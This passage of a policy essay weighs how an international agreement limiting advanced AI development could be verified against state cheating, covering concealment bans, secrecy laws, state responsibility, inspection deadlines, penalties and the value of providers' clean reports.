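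States could also promise not to order concealment. A government prepared to break its main promise would presumably break this one too, but this breach would be easier to prove, because one leaked order could establish it even if nobody knew how many operations the hidden project had performed. The promise might also embolden a government lawyer to object when asked to approve such an order. The first US-Soviet agreement limiting nuclear missiles, in 1972, similarly banned deliberate concealment that would impede verification by satellites and other national means.

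National secrecy laws would remain in force after a government signed an AI agreement. In Britain, a company would still be bound by a secret notice until Parliament changed the law, and in the United States Congress might also have to act. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information already barred officials from classifying information to conceal violations of law. That ban could cover a breach of the agreement if American law incorporated it, but a foreign verifier could not check whether officials complied. In China, a provider that cited the agreement in refusing an order would have no independent court to protect it.

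A clause that makes states responsible for their companies' breaches would add more. Under the usual rule in international law, a private company's conduct counts as the state's if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Courts can set a high standard for this. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not hold the United States responsible for everything the rebels did. To hold a state responsible for a company's secret AI project under that rule, a verifier might need to see the order that the state had classified.

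The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 avoids this problem by making states responsible for their national activities in space, including those of private companies. States must also authorize and continuously supervise those companies. A similar clause for AI would stop a government from escaping blame by calling its provider a rogue company. The MIRI draft comes close, because each member must "prohibit and prevent" forbidden development. But its ban on training is worded in terms of what a state may "permit", which leaves room to argue about violations the government did not know of.

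Strict responsibility might deter honest governments from signing, since any of them could miss a violation. Negotiators could reduce the penalty for a state that promptly reported a violation and stopped it. National law would be a smaller obstacle to this clause than to the others. The state would still need powers to inspect its own companies, and in the United States constitutional limits on searches would apply.

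If an agreement treated refusing access as a breach, a cheating state would have to choose between letting inspectors in and openly breaking the agreement. Baker and colleagues suggest defining such a refusal as a procedural violation, which the verifier could establish without proving what was inside the building. The agreement would need to set a deadline for access, as BIS did for its inspections in China. Otherwise, the state could agree to a visit and keep postponing it. Even with a deadline, the state could still credibly object that an inspection would expose military secrets.

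The MIRI draft cites the 1998 US law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for binding private industry. That law also lets the president refuse an inspection of any US facility if the inspection may threaten national security. A similar exception in an AI law would cover the sites that a foreign verifier would most want to see. The MIRI draft itself requires the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, to approve challenge inspections, and the council generally acts by consensus. Read alone, that provision would let either country block an inspection of itself.

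Finally, an agreement could penalize the state rather than the provider. Fining a provider for obeying an order it could not lawfully refuse does little to deter the government, which can pay the provider's fine. Other countries could instead restrict chip exports, impose sanctions or withdraw shared benefits, and the violating state could not waive these penalties. Baker and colleagues suggest partial penalties when evidence is ambiguous, which would keep a state from avoiding punishment through a series of doubtful cases.

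Such penalties depend on governments being willing to accept the consequences of imposing them. If joint decisions require consensus, the United States or China could again block one against itself, leaving each government to retaliate alone. Penalties on providers would still be worth keeping for negligence and willing collusion, especially if they were smaller for providers that resisted a government order or disclosed it.

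### Should clean reports count at all?

A skeptic can argue that corporate duties are worse than useless against states. A government could announce that a thousand providers had found no violations, and ministers elsewhere could cite that number to justify cutting the budget for inspectors. If providers always obey their government, their reports are no evidence of what it is doing. The MIRI draft makes a related point about asking owners to declare their chips voluntarily: the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding some. On this view, a verifier should give clean reports no weight when it assesses a state.

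Supporters can reply that screening adds little work, because many providers already check who owns their customers, and that evading it takes effort and risks exposure. Baker and colleagues do not include customer screening among their six main layers of verification, but they make a similar case for supplementary methods, such as supplier records, which they consider easy to defeat or limited in scope. Avoiding a weak method may expose the violator to a stronger one. A state that builds a data center underwater to escape satellites may have to hire one of the few companies that can do it, and someone at that company could reveal the project. Likewise, a state that avoids commercial clouds has to build its own site, and one that uses them may have to falsify records that power meter readings can contradict.

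The skeptics are right to doubt clean reports, but the records are still worth having, as supporters argue. A verifier could publish separate findings on private and state violations, and use unconfirmed clean reports only in the findings on private violations. In the findings on state violations, it would use providers' records only where an independent measurement could test them. Separating the findings would also make it harder for a government to present its companies' clean records as its own.

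How much work screening takes depends on the threshold. If the world's roughly 20 million leading AI chips were all in clusters of 38,000, there would be about 530 clusters to check. With clusters of 760 chips, close to the threshold in the US rule, there could be more than 26,000 clusters. With clusters just above the MIRI draft's limit of 16 chips, there could be well over a million. As training methods improve and negotiators lower the threshold to keep up, providers will have to screen many more customers, most of whom will be doing nothing the agreement forbids.
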